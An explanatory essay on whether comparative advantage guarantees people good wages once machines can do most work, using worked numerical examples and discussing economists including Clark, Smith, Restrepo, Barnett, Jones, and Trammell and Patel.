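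The economic historian Gregory Clark writes in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that there was always some wage at which Britain's horses could have stayed in work, but it was too low to pay for their feed. Suppose a tractor did a horse's daily work for 50 cents. No farmer would pay more than that for a day of the horse's work, so if its daily feed cost 60 cents, he would lose money by keeping it even though it could still plough.

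People still keep horses when they want the animal itself and not just its work. The American Horse Council estimated that the United States had more than 6 million horses in 2023, mostly for riding, racing and showing.

### A machine at a dollar an hour

The horse's problem with feed also limits a popular argument that people will always have work. The argument relies on comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo made famous in 1817. Someone who is worse than another at everything can still be useful by doing the work where the disadvantage is smallest.

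Imagine that a machine and a person can each make two products, A and B.

| | A made in an hour | B made in an hour | A given up for each B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Person | 5 | 10 | ½ |

The machine is better at both, so it dominates the person on this list. But the machine gives up two As for every B it makes, while the person gives up only half an A. If the person switches from making As to making Bs for an hour, they make 5 fewer As and 10 more Bs. The machine can then make 10 fewer Bs, which frees a fifth of an hour, enough to make 20 more As. The total output of Bs is unchanged, and there are 15 more As.

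So having the person make B brings a gain even if the machine is at least a thousand times better at everything, as long as the person's disadvantage is smaller for B than for A. A worker who does worse at every task can therefore still be useful. But we can't tell from this argument how much the person will earn.

Suppose anyone can hire another machine for a dollar an hour. A dollar buys 50 B, so nobody will pay a person more than 2 cents for one. A person who makes 10 B an hour can therefore earn at most 20 cents an hour. Making A would earn less, since the machine makes each one for 1 cent and the person's five an hour would bring in only 5 cents. In general, a person can't earn more than it would cost to have a machine do the same work, which here would take the machine a fifth of an hour.

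Earning 20 cents an hour doesn't necessarily make the person poor if A and B are all she needs. Working alone, she could make 10 B or 5 A in an hour. With her 20 cents she can buy 10 B or 20 A, so the machine has made her better off. But she may not be able to afford things that the machine doesn't make cheaper. If her room costs $20 a day, she would have to work 100 hours a day to pay for it, and the rent may go up if the machines need land too.

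The wage also depends on how scarce machines are. The economist Noah Smith argued in *Plentiful, High-Paying Jobs in the Age of AI* (2024) that people could keep well-paid work as long as computing power is limited, because its owners will save it for the tasks where it adds most. In the example, if machines were so scarce that an hour cost $100, the person could earn up to $20. That holds while machines are scarce, but a high price gives companies a reason to build more. If they can build as many as they like for a dollar an hour, the price will come back down, and so will the wage. Smith recognises that AI could compete with people for energy and suggests that governments might have to reserve some for human use.

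### If machines can do all the work

The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) reaches a similar result for a whole economy in *We Won't Be Missed*. He assumes that computers can do every kind of economically valuable work given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work, which growth does not depend on. Plausibly, producing energy is bottleneck work and playing the cello at weddings is supplementary.

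In his model, computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some of the supplementary work. A worker's wage settles at the value of the computing power needed to replace them, just as the person making B earns the price of a fifth of a machine-hour. Labour's share of national income falls towards zero.

That share can fall without any cut in wages. Suppose 100 people each do a fifth as much work as a machine, so together they do the work of 20 machines. Alongside 80 real machines, they earn 20 ÷ (80 + 20) = 20% of all income. If the number of machines grows to 1,980, the same people earn 20 ÷ 2,000 = 1%. If a machine-hour is still worth as much as before, each person earns the same as before, but the economy is twenty times bigger and would shrink by only 1% if they all stopped working.

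Other economists doubt that a machine-hour would keep its value. In *AGI Could Drive Wages Below Subsistence Level*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett (2025) argues that AI workers could multiply much faster than land and other resources that workers need. Each extra worker would then add less than the one before, as happens when more people farm the same field. Wages could fall below the cost of staying alive, as happened to horses. Better technology might make up for this by getting more out of the same field. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

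Restrepo and Barnett agree that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a good wage, but they differ over what becomes scarce when labour is abundant. The history of human wages doesn't settle this disagreement, because no earlier machine could do all of people's work. A tractor, for example, still needed a driver, who earned more because of it.

Charles Jones (2026), an economist at Stanford, stresses in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the world Restrepo describes might take a long time to reach. Most products require many different tasks, and the tasks that machines still do badly hold back the rest. A hospital with instant and perfect image reading can't treat patients faster than its surgeons can operate. As long as such tasks remain, the people who do them may become more valuable. This fits what has happened to radiologists so far, but it gives no reason to expect that machines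 will keep doing any particular task badly.

Even in Restrepo's model, a low wage means a low income only for people who live on their wages. Unlike horses, people can own machines. Suppose 10 cents of the machine's hourly dollar is profit for its owner. Someone with 100 machines would receive $10 an hour, fifty times what making B would pay her. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that if machines can fully replace labour, nearly all income will go to the owners of capital, and inequality will keep growing unless governments tax capital heavily. Countries would probably have to coordinate this tax, because owners can avoid it by moving their machines abroad.
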